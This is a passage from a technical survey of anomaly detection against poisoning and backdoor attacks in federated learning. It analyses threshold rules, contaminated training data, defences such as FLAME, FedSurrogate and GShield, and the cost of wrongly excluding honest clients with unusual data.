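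Li and colleagues (2020) assume that suitable public data exist, because designing the model's architecture would require some anyway. For each task, they trained the model centrally on the benchmark's test data and stored its weights after every step. This was a favourable case, because test data come from the same source as the clients' data. Central training also left out the differences between clients. In the MNIST experiment, most clients held only two digits, while the central training used all ten. They found the effect of this difference small compared with that of added noise or sign-flipping, but it might not be small compared with that of a subtler attack.

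A closer simulation would divide the public data among artificial clients and run the real training code on each share, but the amount of data limits the number of clients. MNIST has 10,000 test images and each client in that experiment held 600, so the server could simulate only 16 clients without reusing images.

Stored updates come from real clients, so they represent honest behaviour well if they cover the same kinds of clients and the same stage of training. They are clean only if no client misbehaved while the server was collecting them, or if the server can check them in some other way. Li and colleagues fitted their 2019 autoencoder to updates the server had collected before detection began, but they do not explain how the server would know these were normal. An operator could collect updates during a pilot with a few trusted hospitals, although those hospitals may not be typical.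 Stored updates also become outdated as the model changes. A large archive can contain less information than its size suggests, since 2,000 updates from 100 clients over 20 rounds describe only 100 datasets.

Updates from the current round always match the current model and the clients taking part, but they are clean only if every client is honest, in which case there are no attacks to detect. Otherwise, the contamination rate equals the attackers' share of the clients. The server can at least avoid fitting the detector to the update it is about to score. For instance, it could split 100 clients into ten groups and score each group with a detector fitted to updates from the other nine. This prevents a client from using its own update to lower its score directly, but the other attackers' updates still influence the detector.

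### What contamination costs

The best measurements of how much contaminated training data reduces detection performance come from network traffic rather than client updates. Zong and colleagues report that DAGMM's F1 score on KDDCUP fell from 0.937 with clean training data to 0.857 with 5% contamination. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger drop. The table gives its F1 scores in percent, averaged over 20 runs. NSL-KDD is a revised version of KDDCUP without the duplicate records.

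| Detector and dataset | Clean | 5% | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGMM, KDDCUP | 93.8 | 76.3 | 59.1 | 40.7 |
| Autoencoder, KDDCUP | 93.8 | 82.7 | 71.4 | 69.9 |
| DAGMM, NSL-KDD | 86.0 | 84.7 | 79.5 | 77.7 |
| Autoencoder, NSL-KDD | 94.1 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 81.1 |

Variation between runs may explain the difference between the two results for DAGMM at 5%. Nkashama and colleagues observed a standard deviation of 21 points between runs at that level, so a score of 85.7 is well within their range. They attribute the decline to the mixture model, which cannot ignore outliers. Contaminated records take up some of the probability density, which leaves normal records in regions where the model assigns low probability.

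DAGMM lost much less on NSL-KDD. One plausible reason is that duplicate anomalies form a dense cluster, which a density model easily learns as normal. Attackers who send nearly identical updates could have the same effect on a federated detector.

A small amount of contamination can also hide a particular attack from the detector. Nkashama and colleagues added botnet records to the training data of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a newer traffic dataset, until they made up 1% of it. The autoencoder's overall F1 fell from 63% to 53%, and it no longer detected any botnet traffic. One percent of this dataset is tens of thousands of records, so a client that repeats the same fault in every stored round is a closer comparison than a single bad update in a round of 100.

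These figures may understate the harm from contamination in practice, because Nkashama and colleagues used labelled test records to find the threshold with the best F1 score, and a server has no such labels. Traffic records and client updates are also very different kinds of data, so the table is not a forecast for federated learning. But it does show that a detector with an excellent score on clean data can fail at contamination levels well below the 30% that many federated experiments use.

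### Selecting a probably clean subset

If the server has no clean examples, it can make a rough first selection and fit the final detector to the updates that pass. This works only if the rough selection removes more abnormal updates than honest ones.

Huang (2025), in *Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning*, uses two variational autoencoders for this, in a method called DVTG (Dual-VAE with Truncated Gaussian). The server fits the first one to updates from all clients in the early rounds and keeps the half with the lowest reconstruction errors. It fits the second one to that half only. In later rounds the second network scores every client, and the server excludes those whose error exceeds

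$$\tau=\mu_{\text{clean}}+2\sigma_{\text{clean}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors in the selected half.

Keeping half the updates assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious. The method also needs the malicious updates to have high errors under the first network, even though that network was trained on them. If 30 of 100 clients send nearly identical bad updates and the network learns to rebuild them well, all 30 could be among the 50 it keeps, which would raise the contamination from 30% to 60%. Lin and colleagues' free-rider, whose update had the lowest error of all 100, would also have passed this selection.

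The second network limits each number in the code to between −2.5 and 2.5 by replacing the usual normal prior with a truncated one. The encoder's distribution must stay within the same limits for the training penalty to be finite. The limits could help detect updates that lie far out along the learned directions, because rebuilding them requires a large code. The truncation should change little for ordinary updates, because a standard normal variable already falls within these limits about 98.8% of the time.

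Huang tested DVTG on MNIST with 100 clients, most of which held two digits. When 10 to 30% of clients flipped signs, its F1 score was 0.91 to 0.92, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 for a single VAE. With added noise, its F1 score was at least 0.97. When 30% of clients flipped signs, the global model's accuracy stabilised near 90%, compared with about 50% without a defence. However, the single VAE used a fixed threshold, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the cleaner subset rather than the truncation or the new threshold.

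Some of the detection figures are also inconsistent with each other. For a single VAE with 10% of clients adding noise, the thesis reports a precision of 0.899, a recall of 0.826 and an F1 of 0.764. F1 is an average of precision and recall, so it must lie between them when all three are computed from the same counts. Averaging each measure separately over several rounds could produce such numbers, but it would make them harder to interpret.

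The threshold may also flag too many honest clients, because the half with the lowest errors has a lower mean and a smaller spread than honest clients as a whole. Suppose nobody is malicious, the errors follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the second network leaves them unchanged. The selected half then has a mean of $\mu-0.80\sigma$ and a standard deviation of $0.60\sigma$. The threshold is therefore about $\mu+0.41\sigma$, and 34% of honest clients exceed it. The precision that Huang reports implies far fewer false alarms, so these assumptions must not hold for the real errors. An operator should still test the rule on a round without attackers before using it.

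Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*, simulate 20 small mobile base stations that jointly learn when to switch themselves off to save power. The server first calculates how far each station's parameters have moved from the previous global model, compares these distances between stations, and keeps the few stations closest to the others on average. It then fits an autoencoder to that reliable set and excludes every station whose reconstruction error is above the average for all stations.

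According to the published equations, the first step compares only the lengths of the updates. A reversed update has the same length as the honest one, so it is just as likely to enter the reliable set. Each station's network has roughly 3,300 parameters, and the second step trains the autoencoder on only "a few" vectors of that size.

Even so, the defence restored almost normal performance when five stations trained on corrupted data. When three attackers used an attack designed to keep their malicious parameters close to honest ones, the defence restored throughput to about 81% of normal and energy efficiency to about 82%, compared with at most 75% and 72% for Krum. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder is less reliable when attackers try to look normal. They measure the defence by network performance, which does not show how many honest stations it excluded.

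A detector can also repeat the selection during training. DUAD, one of the methods in the network-traffic comparison, periodically clusters the training examples and continues training on the clusters that vary least. With 12% contamination, its F1 on KDDCUP was 88.0%, compared with 40.7% for DAGMM. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where some attacks closely resemble normal traffic, its F1 fell from 67.5% to 43.7%. Keeping the least variable clusters would be risky with client updates, because colluding attackers' updates may resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do.

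Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, keep all the examples but change the autoencoder's training objective to

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z-c\rVert^2 .$$

The second term pulls every code $z$ towards a learned centre $c$, which makes it harder for the network to encode anomalies in a separate region. With 12% contamination, this autoencoder scored 93.3% on KDDCUP, compared with 69.9% for the standard one. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, its score fell from 63.0% to 42.0%, while the standard one's fell from 60.2% to 23.4%. The CSE-CIC-IDS2018 comparison needs some caution because the new autoencoder's figures are identical to those the 2022 paper gave for its ordinary autoencoder, which already included a penalty on the code.

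### Thresholds based on the current round

Li and colleagues exclude every client whose error exceeds the round's mean. Unless all the errors are equal, at least one is above the mean, so this rule excludes at least one client in every round, even when every client is honest. It usually excludes many more. Out of 100 honest clients, it excludes about 50 if their errors follow a normal distribution and about 37 if they follow an exponential distribution.

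In a test with only honest clients, Li and colleagues found a negligible loss of accuracy. This could happen even if dozens of clients were excluded per round, because averaging updates from 50 randomly chosen clients usually works almost as well as averaging updates from 100. But exclusions may not be random. A client with unusual data could have an above-average error every round and never contribute to the model.

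A very large error can also raise the mean so much that the server accepts other abnormal clients. Suppose 89 honest clients each have an error of 1, ten abnormal clients each have an error of 5, and one broken client has an error of 1,000. The mean is 11.4, so the server excludes only the broken client.

The median, which Li and colleagues suggest as an alternative, does not have this weakness. However, when 100 clients all have different scores, it always excludes 50 of them. If ten clients are attackers, at least 40 of those excluded are honest. The median does exclude every attacker as long as attackers make up at most half the clients and all score higher than the honest ones.

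A quantile rule lets the server choose what share of updates to exclude, such as the top 10% by anomaly score. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, compared detectors by setting the threshold so that the number of flags equalled the known number of anomalies. A server does not know how many clients are attackers. If it flags ten of 100 clients and only two are attackers, at least eight flags are wrong. If there are 30 attackers, at least 20 go unflagged.

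A threshold set at the mean error plus a multiple of the standard deviation doesn't force an exclusion in every round. Huang notes that earlier work on time series used three standard deviations, but argues that federated learning needs two because honest updates vary more. This reasoning is weak, because the standard deviation already grows with the variation. If errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean flags 2.3% of them and one three above flags 0.13%, however wide the distribution is. For other distributions, these shares can reach 20% and 10%.

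In small rounds, an outlier can inflate the standard deviation so much that it stays below the threshold. For example, if five clients have errors of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0, the mean is 2.64 and the standard deviation is 3.56. A threshold of two standard deviations above the mean is then 9.75, which no client exceeds. With five clients, no error can ever exceed this threshold, because among $n$ values none can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt n$ standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.79 for $n=5$. For the same reason, a threshold of three standard deviations cannot flag anyone in a round of ten.

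A more robust rule replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the median distance from the median:

$$\tau=\operatorname{median}(e)+k\times1.4826\times\operatorname{MAD}(e).$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. In the example, the median is 1.1 and the MAD is 0.1, so with $k=3$ the threshold is 1.54 and only the client with an error of 9.0 exceeds it. If fewer than half the clients are abnormal, those clients cannot raise the threshold without limit, because the median stays within the range of honest errors and the MAD cannot exceed the width of that range. The drawback is that the rule estimates normal variation from the majority. If 12 of 20 hospitals have errors very close to 1 and the other eight use a different scanner and have errors around 2, the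 rule flags all eight.

### Conformal calibration

The server can instead set the threshold from honest updates that it did not use to fit the detector. Conformal calibration does this in a way that controls the false positive rate without assuming any particular distribution of scores. The server first scores $m$ such calibration updates. For a new update with score $s$, it then calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{m+1},$$

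where the count is the number of calibration scores at least as high as $s$. It flags the update if $p\le\alpha$. With 99 calibration updates and $\alpha=0.05$, it flags a new update when at most four calibration scores are as high.

If a new honest update and the calibration updates are *exchangeable*, the chance of flagging the new one is at most $\alpha$. Exchangeability means that reordering the updates would not change their joint probability, so the new one is equally likely to hold any rank among them. This bound limits false alarms even if the detector is useless, but it does not guarantee that attackers are detected. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a detector that cannot tell attackers from honest clients would flag only about 5% of attackers.

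The number of calibration updates limits how strict the threshold can be. With $m$ calibration updates, the smallest possible $p$-value is $1/(m+1)$, so a false positive rate of 5% requires at least 19 updates, 1% requires 99, and 0.1% requires 999.

In federated learning, exchangeability is a strong assumption. Updates from rounds 5 and 50 are not exchangeable if the model has changed in between, nor are simulated and real updates if the public data differ from the clients' data. Scores on the updates used to fit the detector tend to be too low, so they cannot be used for calibration either. DVTG's threshold has this problem because it comes from the same subset used to train the second network.

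The guarantee also applies to honest clients on average, not to each one. If 5% of honest clients have unusual data, the server could flag them in every round, never flag the others, and still have a false positive rate of 5%.

Contamination causes the opposite error. Suppose five of the 99 calibration updates come from attackers and have very high scores. A new attacker whose score is lower than those five gets a $p$ of at least 0.06, so the server cannot flag it at $\alpha=0.05$, even if it scores higher than every honest client.

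### How many flagged clients are attackers

Precision falls as attackers become rarer. If a share $\pi$ of clients are attackers and the detector catches a share $r$ of them while flagging a share $f$ of honest clients, the proportion of flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If 1% of clients are attackers and the detector catches 95% of them while flagging 5% of honest clients, only 16% of the flagged clients are attackers. With the same detector, precision would be 68% if 10% of clients were attackers and 89% if 30% were.

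For half the flags to be correct when 1% of clients are attackers, the false positive rate must fall to just under 1%. With conformal calibration, this requires more than 100 clean calibration updates. Alternatively, the server can act only on clients flagged in two consecutive rounds. If false alarms were independent between rounds, this would raise precision to about 78% and lower the share of attackers caught from 95% to 90%. But false alarms are often not independent, because a client with unusual data is likely to get a high score in both rounds.

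The response to a flag matters as much as the false positive rate. At a 5% false positive rate, an honest client that takes part in 20 rounds has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once, if the rounds are independent. Leaving its update out of one round does little harm, but permanently removing clients or withholding their payment after a single flag would eventually punish most honest clients.

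### Excluding a client or reducing its weight

A threshold can treat two nearly identical clients very differently. If it is 1.00, a client with a score of 1.01 loses all its influence and a client with a score of 0.99 keeps all of it. Li and colleagues also tried a gradual alternative, the *credit score*, which replaces each client's weight in the average with

$$\alpha_k=\frac{n_kA_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_jA_j^{-L}} .$$

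Here $n_k$ is the client's number of training examples, and $A_k$ is its anomaly score, which is one plus its reconstruction error, divided by one plus the lowest error in the round. The exponent $L$ sets how strongly the rule penalizes high scores. With $L=0$, the rule is ordinary federated averaging. Li and colleagues used $L=2$.

If four clients have equal amounts of data and errors of 0, 0, 0 and 9, their anomaly scores are 1, 1, 1 and 10, and their weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 : 0.01. The last client has 0.3% of the total weight instead of 25%. If it has ten times as much data as each of the others, its share is 3.2%. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a larger exponent $L$ when one client holds much of the data, and raising $L$ to 3 here would bring the share back to 0.3%.

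Because the anomaly score adds 1 to each error, the rule weights clients almost equally when all the errors are small. If three clients have an error of 0.0001 and the fourth has 0.003, the fourth client's error is 30 times as large, but it keeps 24.9% of the weight. Dividing each error by the round's median error instead would give the fourth client a score of 30 and about 0.04% of the weight. But an honest client with twice the median error would then get only a quarter of the weight of a client at the median, even if both errors were tiny.

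The new weights change how much each client's data count. Li and colleagues argue that they preserve the convergence of federated averaging because they add up to one, so the change amounts to a lower learning rate. This conclusion does not follow, because weights that add up to one do not shrink the step. If one hospital always has a high score, training may still converge, but to a model that fits the other hospitals' patients better. Excluding that hospital in every round has a stronger version of the same effect.

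Gradual weights limit some kinds of damage. In the four-client example, suppose the fourth update differs from the others by a distance $\ell$, entirely in directions the autoencoder cannot rebuild, so its error is $\ell^2$. Its effect on the average is its weight times $\ell$, which peaks at about 0.09 when $\ell$ is 0.64 and then shrinks because the weight falls faster than the distance grows. With ordinary averaging, the effect is $\ell/4$, which has no limit. But if the difference lies along directions the autoencoder rebuilds perfectly, the error is zero and the fourth client keeps its full 25% weight, however far its update is from the others.

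## Telling honest clients with unusual data from attackers

An honest client's update can get a high anomaly score because the client's data are unusual. If one hospital treats a disease that the others rarely see, its updates may look as strange as an attacker's. Sometimes an honest update and a malicious one are identical, and the server needs other information to tell them apart, such as trusted test data or the client's behaviour in earlier rounds.

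### How a client's data shape its update

Suppose a network learns to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Its earlier layers turn each image into a list of features $h$, and its output layer has a list of weights $w_c$ for each digit $c$. If the model gives digit $c$ a probability of $p_c$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes that digit's weights by

$$\Delta w_c=\eta\,(y_c-p_c)\,h,$$

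where $y_c$ is 1 if the image's label is $c$ and 0 otherwise.

The table assumes $\eta=1$ and an untrained model that gives each digit a probability of 0.5. The average features are (0.5, 1) for the digit 1 and (1, 0.5) for the digit 7.

| Client's images | Labels | Change in the weights for 7 | Cosine with the honest client holding only 7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1s, half 7s | Correct | (0.125, −0.125) | 0.32 |
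| Only 7s | Correct | (0.5, 0.25) | 1 |
| Only 1s | Correct | (−0.25, −0.5) | −0.8 |
| Only 1s | All changed to 7 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.8 |

The two honest clients that each have only one digit move the model in nearly opposite directions, and their updates are about three times as long as the balanced client's. The update from the client with false labels resembles that of the honest client with 7s much more than the other honest clients' updates do.

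If a model classifies only 1s and 7s, the output weights for 1 always change by the same amount as those for 7, in the opposite direction. With all ten digits, an honest client that holds only 7s mainly changes the weights for 7. In an untrained model, those weights change nine times as much as the weights for any other digit and account for 90% of the squared change in the output weights.

### How experiments simulate varied data

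Most benchmark datasets don't come divided among clients, so researchers divide them artificially. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli et al., 2026) reviews the usual methods. The harshest method cuts the data into small shards, often with one class in each, and gives each client one or two.

The most common method of dividing data unevenly among clients uses a Dirichlet distribution. For each class, the researcher draws random shares that add up to one and divides the examples accordingly. With five clients, the shares might be 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3%. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the shares are, and published values range from 0.01 to 10,000. With many clients, the standard deviation of the shares is roughly $1/\sqrt\alpha$ times their average. That is about 10% of the average at $\alpha=100$ and 140% at $\alpha=0.5$. With 20 clients and $\alpha=0.5$,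 a client has about an 11% chance of getting fewer than five of the 5,000 training images in a given CIFAR-10 class.

A Dirichlet split varies how many handwritten 7s each client holds, but draws them all from the same pool. It therefore creates clients with rare classes, but not clients with unusual handwriting or a different scanner. A low false positive rate on such a split is only weak evidence that a detector will accept honest clients whose handwriting or scanner differs. A natural split keeps each original owner's data separate, as FEMNIST does with its writers. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues recommend natural splits for the main test and Dirichlet splits for controlled comparisons.

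### What an update cannot show

Some people write a 7 that looks like other people's 1. If an honest client's 7s have average features of (0.5, 1), its update is identical to that of the client with false labels in the table, so no detector that sees only the updates can tell the two clients apart.

Backdoor attacks can also resemble honest training on unusual data. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors against attackers who put a small red square in the corner of some images and label them "automobile". An honest client that photographs only cars, with a camera that stamps a red mark on every picture, could teach the model much the same association.

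A server can still identify many abnormal clients from their updates, such as free-riders that return the global model unchanged. It can also detect false labels if enough honest clients hold similar images with correct labels, or if it has labelled examples of its own. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three clients training on network traffic flipped labels. That client's validation accuracy dropped sharply, while the honest clients' accuracy remained stable. But a model trained only on 7s would also do badly on a test set of all ten digits, so low accuracy does not prove that a client is hostile. If only one client holds a certain kind of image and the server doesn't know the right label, no method can determine whether that client's labels are correct.

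*A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) notes that robust aggregation assumes poisoned updates lie far from honest ones. The remedies below replace or supplement that assumption with others, which can also fail.

### Clustering the updates

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) measures the angle between every pair of clients' models and applies HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves the rest as outliers. Because FLAME requires a cluster to contain more than half the clients, it keeps only one cluster and excludes everyone outside it, including any minority of honest clients whose models point in a different direction. The server then shortens long updates to the round's median length, averages the updates it kept and adds random noise to remove what is left of a backdoor.

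FLAME did well on traffic from household devices, which was naturally split among clients. With 40 attackers among 100 clients, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues report a "true positive rate" of 95.2%, but they define it with the formula for precision. Combined with their other figures, this implies that FLAME caught all 40 attackers and flagged two of the 60 honest clients, a false positive rate of 3.3%.

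The filter failed when 80 attackers among 200 clients poisoned varying amounts of data, which left no clear gap between honest and malicious models. By the paper's definitions, the filter alone admitted all 80 attackers and excluded about 80 of the 120 honest clients, and the backdoor worked every time. Adding clipping and noise stopped the backdoor completely, even though detection remained poor.

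The same thing happened on CIFAR-10 when each client held mostly one class. FLAME no longer detected the poisoned models, but the noise still blocked the backdoor, and accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. The test covered one round, when the model was almost fully trained, so it does not show how much wrongly excluding honest clients over many rounds would harm the model.

A server could protect honest minorities by accepting several clusters, but it would then have to decide how small a cluster to accept. In one FLAME experiment, 40 attackers split into eight groups of five, and each group planted a different backdoor. A rule that accepts a cluster of five similar hospitals might also accept a group of attackers that size.

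Abacha and colleagues compared FLAME with other defences on a Dirichlet split with $\alpha=0.5$, where four of the 20 clients were attackers. FedGrad compares gradients in the final layer, AlignIns compares the directions and signs of updates, and Snowball uses clustering. They ran a shortened version of Snowball. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results when all attackers used the same trigger.

| Defence | Attackers detected | Honest clients flagged | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor success |
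|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |
| FedGrad | 100% | 71.5% | 80.9% | 0.9% |
| Snowball | 100% | 87.6% | 69.9% | 5.0% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% | 40.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 87.9% | 1.6% |

AlignIns flagged honest clients more often than attackers. FLAME's false positive rate stayed between 31.4% and 32.0% across all four datasets and all three attacks, which suggests that the rate depended little on the data. With 20 clients, the smallest cluster FLAME accepts has 11 members. If it keeps exactly 11 clients and catches all four attackers, it excludes five of the 16 honest clients, or 31%.

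FedSurrogate, proposed by Abacha and colleagues, also starts with a majority cluster, but it looks only at the five layers in which clients disagree most. It then gives each client a second score, averaged over rounds, and readmits some excluded clients. It keeps the updates that remain flagged but replaces their five suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client and reduces their weight to 0.3. An honest client with unusual data would therefore keep some influence but lose the layers in which it differed most.

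A false positive rate of 9.1% means that between one and two honest clients are wrongly flagged per round. Averaging scores over rounds should remove occasional false alarms, but a client whose data are always unusual could remain flagged throughout training. The test also made attackers easier to spot, because they trained for five passes over their data while honest clients trained for two. The paper describes a high second score as a sign of honesty, but its published rule readmits clients with low ones, so anyone implementing the method would need to check which direction is correct.

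### Learning a profile in attack-free rounds

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that no client is hostile during the first 5 to 15 rounds. In each of these rounds, the server compares the clients' last-layer gradients, splits the clients into two groups by similarity and keeps the larger, denser group. It fits a Gaussian to that group's similarity scores, and in later rounds it accepts only clients whose scores lie close enough to the Gaussian's mean.

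Splitting the clients into two groups makes little sense while all of them are supposed to be honest. The server excludes the smaller group from both the model and the profile of normal behaviour. Suppose 80% of clients have similarity scores around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the other 20% have the same spread around 0.5. If the server profiles only the larger group, a client at 0.5 is six standard deviations from the mean and will fail almost any threshold. If it profiles everyone, the mean is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so the same client is only 1.8 standard deviations away and would probably pass, as would an attacker with the same score.

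GShield's tests split the data unevenly among 50 clients (Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.5$). Between 5% and 25% of the clients were attackers, who relabelled one class as another. On one network-traffic dataset, with 25% attackers and five attack-free rounds, the global model trained with GShield recognised 76.8% of examples from the attacked class, while FLAME, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all stayed below 0.3%. On clothing images, GShield reached 92.3% and the others between 80.5% and 88.8%.

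Sameera and colleagues claim in the text an improvement of about 23% on the clothing images with 5% attackers, but their table shows a gain of less than three points. They measure the global model's accuracy and do not report how many attackers GShield detected or how many honest clients it excluded.

### Averaging small random groups

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed *bucketing* in 2022. The server divides the clients into small random groups, averages the updates within each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. If honest updates vary independently, averaging groups of $s$ clients divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt s$. The group averages therefore resemble one another more than individual updates do, and the robust rule is less likely to discard honest information.

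As in the earlier five-client example, the median of individual updates does not reflect a change that only a few clients with a rare class make. Suppose 20% of clients make such a change. In random groups of four, about 59% of groups contain at least one of them ($1-0.8^4$), so the median of the group averages reflects part of the change. But if 20% of clients are attackers, the same share of groups contain an attacker, and the median is no longer safe. Grouping therefore assumes that attackers are rare enough for most groups to contain none.

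Grouping also makes detection harder. Averaging over a group of $s$ clients shrinks an attacker's deviation by a factor of $s$, but shrinks honest variation by only $\sqrt s$. In a group of four, an attacker six standard deviations from the honest average shifts the group average by only three of the group average's own standard deviations. The server also can't tell which member of a flagged group caused the problem. It could reshuffle the groups every round and look for clients that keep appearing in flagged ones, but an honest client with unusual data could keep appearing too.

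### Comparing updates with a trusted reference

FLTrust compares each client's update with a reference update that the server trains on clean data. In the example above, if the server's data contain equal numbers of 1s and 7s, the reference has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with each honest client that holds a single digit and −0.32 with the client that uses false labels. The reference therefore separates these clients, which are hard to tell apart by comparing their updates with one another. But the honest client whose 7s look like 1s also gets −0.32, because the server's data contain only the common way of writing a 7.

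The reference can be badly wrong if the server's data lack a class. Suppose an untrained ten-digit model gives every digit a probability of 0.1, and the server has equal numbers of every digit except 9. The server's first training step raises the output biases (constants added to each digit's score) for the other nine digits and lowers the one for 9. An honest client that holds only 9s changes these biases in exactly the opposite direction, so the cosine similarity between the two bias updates is −1. The client would look like an attacker even though it has the data the model most needs.

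In *Fed-Credit* (2024), FLTrust reached 72.26% accuracy on non-IID MNIST when no client was malicious, while ordinary averaging reached about 96%. Slow convergence may explain part of the gap, because FLTrust converged more slowly than other rules in *Fed-Credit*. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) warns that a server may be unable to get data that represent all its clients.

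If the server does have suitable data, it doesn't need most clients to be honest. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, use a trusted dataset to group clients by loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Their method requires only the server and one client to be honest. They report that it clearly outperformed the median, the trimmed mean and Krum against attacks that flipped labels, reversed signs or added noise.

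### Comparing a client with its own past

A server can also judge each client against its own earlier behaviour. A hospital whose updates always differ from the others' in the same way would look normal, while a client that suddenly changed would stand out. For example, *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) looks for clients whose loss stops improving or jumps abruptly. If the clients report these losses themselves, an attacker can make up a plausible series.

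This approach assumes that the client was honest when the server recorded its baseline. It can miss a client that has used false labels since the first round, because that client's record is consistent.

Building up a record also takes time. One of the main tests in the defence from *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) can't flag a client until that client has appeared at least five times. In the paper's experiments, ten of 100 clients took part in each of 200 rounds, so a typical client needed about 50 rounds, a quarter of the training, to appear five times. In a system with millions of phones, many clients might never appear that often.

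### What excluding honest clients costs

Excluding honest clients does the most damage when they hold data that nobody else has. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues showing that classical robust methods can filter out honest clients with rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. *Is Shapley Value fair?* (2021) found that federated learning also puts clients with unusual data at a disadvantage when it selects participants and assigns rewards. A hospital with unusual data could therefore lose both its influence on the model and its payment, and then receive a model that works poorly for its patients.

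Overall test accuracy can hide this harm. If 5% of test examples come from a minority group and accuracy on them falls from 85% to 35%, overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 points. FedSurrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the three attacks, was 2.4 points below that of ordinary averaging. This figure does not show whether the loss was spread evenly or fell mostly on a few clients or classes.

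The same uncertainty applies to larger losses. On non-IID MNIST without attackers, *Fed-Credit* reports 93.08% accuracy for MultiKrum and 85.30% for Krum, compared with about 96% for ordinary averaging. Krum's loss of almost 11 points could mean that the model did somewhat worse on every digit or that it never learned one of the ten.

To find out which clients the detector harms, the server can ask every client to test the global model on its own data, then compare the accuracy reported by clients it often flags with that of the rest. Hostile clients can lie about their results, so low accuracy reported by a flagged client does not prove that it is honest. When the clients are hospitals or companies, the operator can ask for a sample of the data or send an expert to check the labels before excluding anyone. These checks are rarely possible with phones, so giving a flagged phone's updates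 less weight is safer than permanently excluding it.

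## Keeping the detector valid as training and data change

A detector that separates honest clients from attackers in round 10 can fail by round 100, even if nobody tries to mislead it. Updates change as the model learns, clients' data change, and each round includes a different group of clients. The server can refit the detector to account for these changes, but attackers can then influence which updates it accepts.

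### How each kind of change shows in the scores

As the model converges, every client's score changes, because honest updates usually get shorter and may also agree less. Suppose each honest update has a part of length 3 that all clients share and a part of length 1 that is specific to the client and at right angles to all the other parts. Two honest updates then have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Once the model has learned most of what the clients have in common, the shared part might have a length of 0.5, and the cosine similarity falls to 0.2. A rule that requires a similarity of at least 0.5 would accept every honest client early in training but reject them all later.

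Data drift often changes only one client's score. A hospital that replaces its scanner might go from a typical score of 1 to a score of 3 and stay there. An attacker who takes over the hospital's computer could cause the same jump, so the server's operator has to ask the hospital what happened. If many clients' data change together, as when phone users all start typing about an election, most scores move together too, and the change is easy to confuse with an effect of training.

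A detector's threshold can change between rounds because different clients take part, even when no client's behaviour changes. Suppose one honest client always has an error of 1.3, while 80% of the other clients have an error of 1 and 20% have an error of 2. If nine of the others, chosen at random, join this client in each round and the server excludes everyone above the round's mean, it excludes this client whenever two or fewer of the nine have an error of 2, which happens in about 74% of rounds.

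The number of attackers also varies from round to round. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues calculate in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) that if 5 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20 per round, about 68% of rounds include at least one attacker. In the other rounds, a rule that excludes a fixed number of clients would exclude only honest ones.

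### Why a fixed threshold goes stale

Suppose an autoencoder always leaves a squared error equal to 10% of an update's squared length. Early in training, honest updates have a length of 2 and an error of 0.4, so the server sets the threshold at 0.5. Later, honest updates have a length of 1 and an error of 0.1. An abnormal update of length 2 is now twice as long as an honest one, but it still passes because its error is only 0.4. The old threshold accepts any update up to 2.2 times the honest length.

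A detector that also flags unusually low scores makes the opposite mistake when honest updates shrink. In the earlier example with 3,000 coordinates, a recycled update with half the normal spread had an energy 29 standard deviations below the mean. If all honest updates shrink by half, they have that same energy, and the typicality test flags every honest client as a free-rider.

Dividing each error by the round's median error fixes the scale problem as long as most clients are honest. In the late round, the abnormal update would have four times the median error. But this scaling does not correct for changes in the direction of updates, so an autoencoder fitted to early updates may no longer capture the patterns in later ones.

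### FLDetector

Some detectors try to predict how each client's update should change. *FLDetector* predicts client $i$'s gradient from its previous one and from how far the global model has moved:

$$\hat g_i^t=g_i^{t-1}+\hat H^t\,(w_t-w_{t-1}).$$

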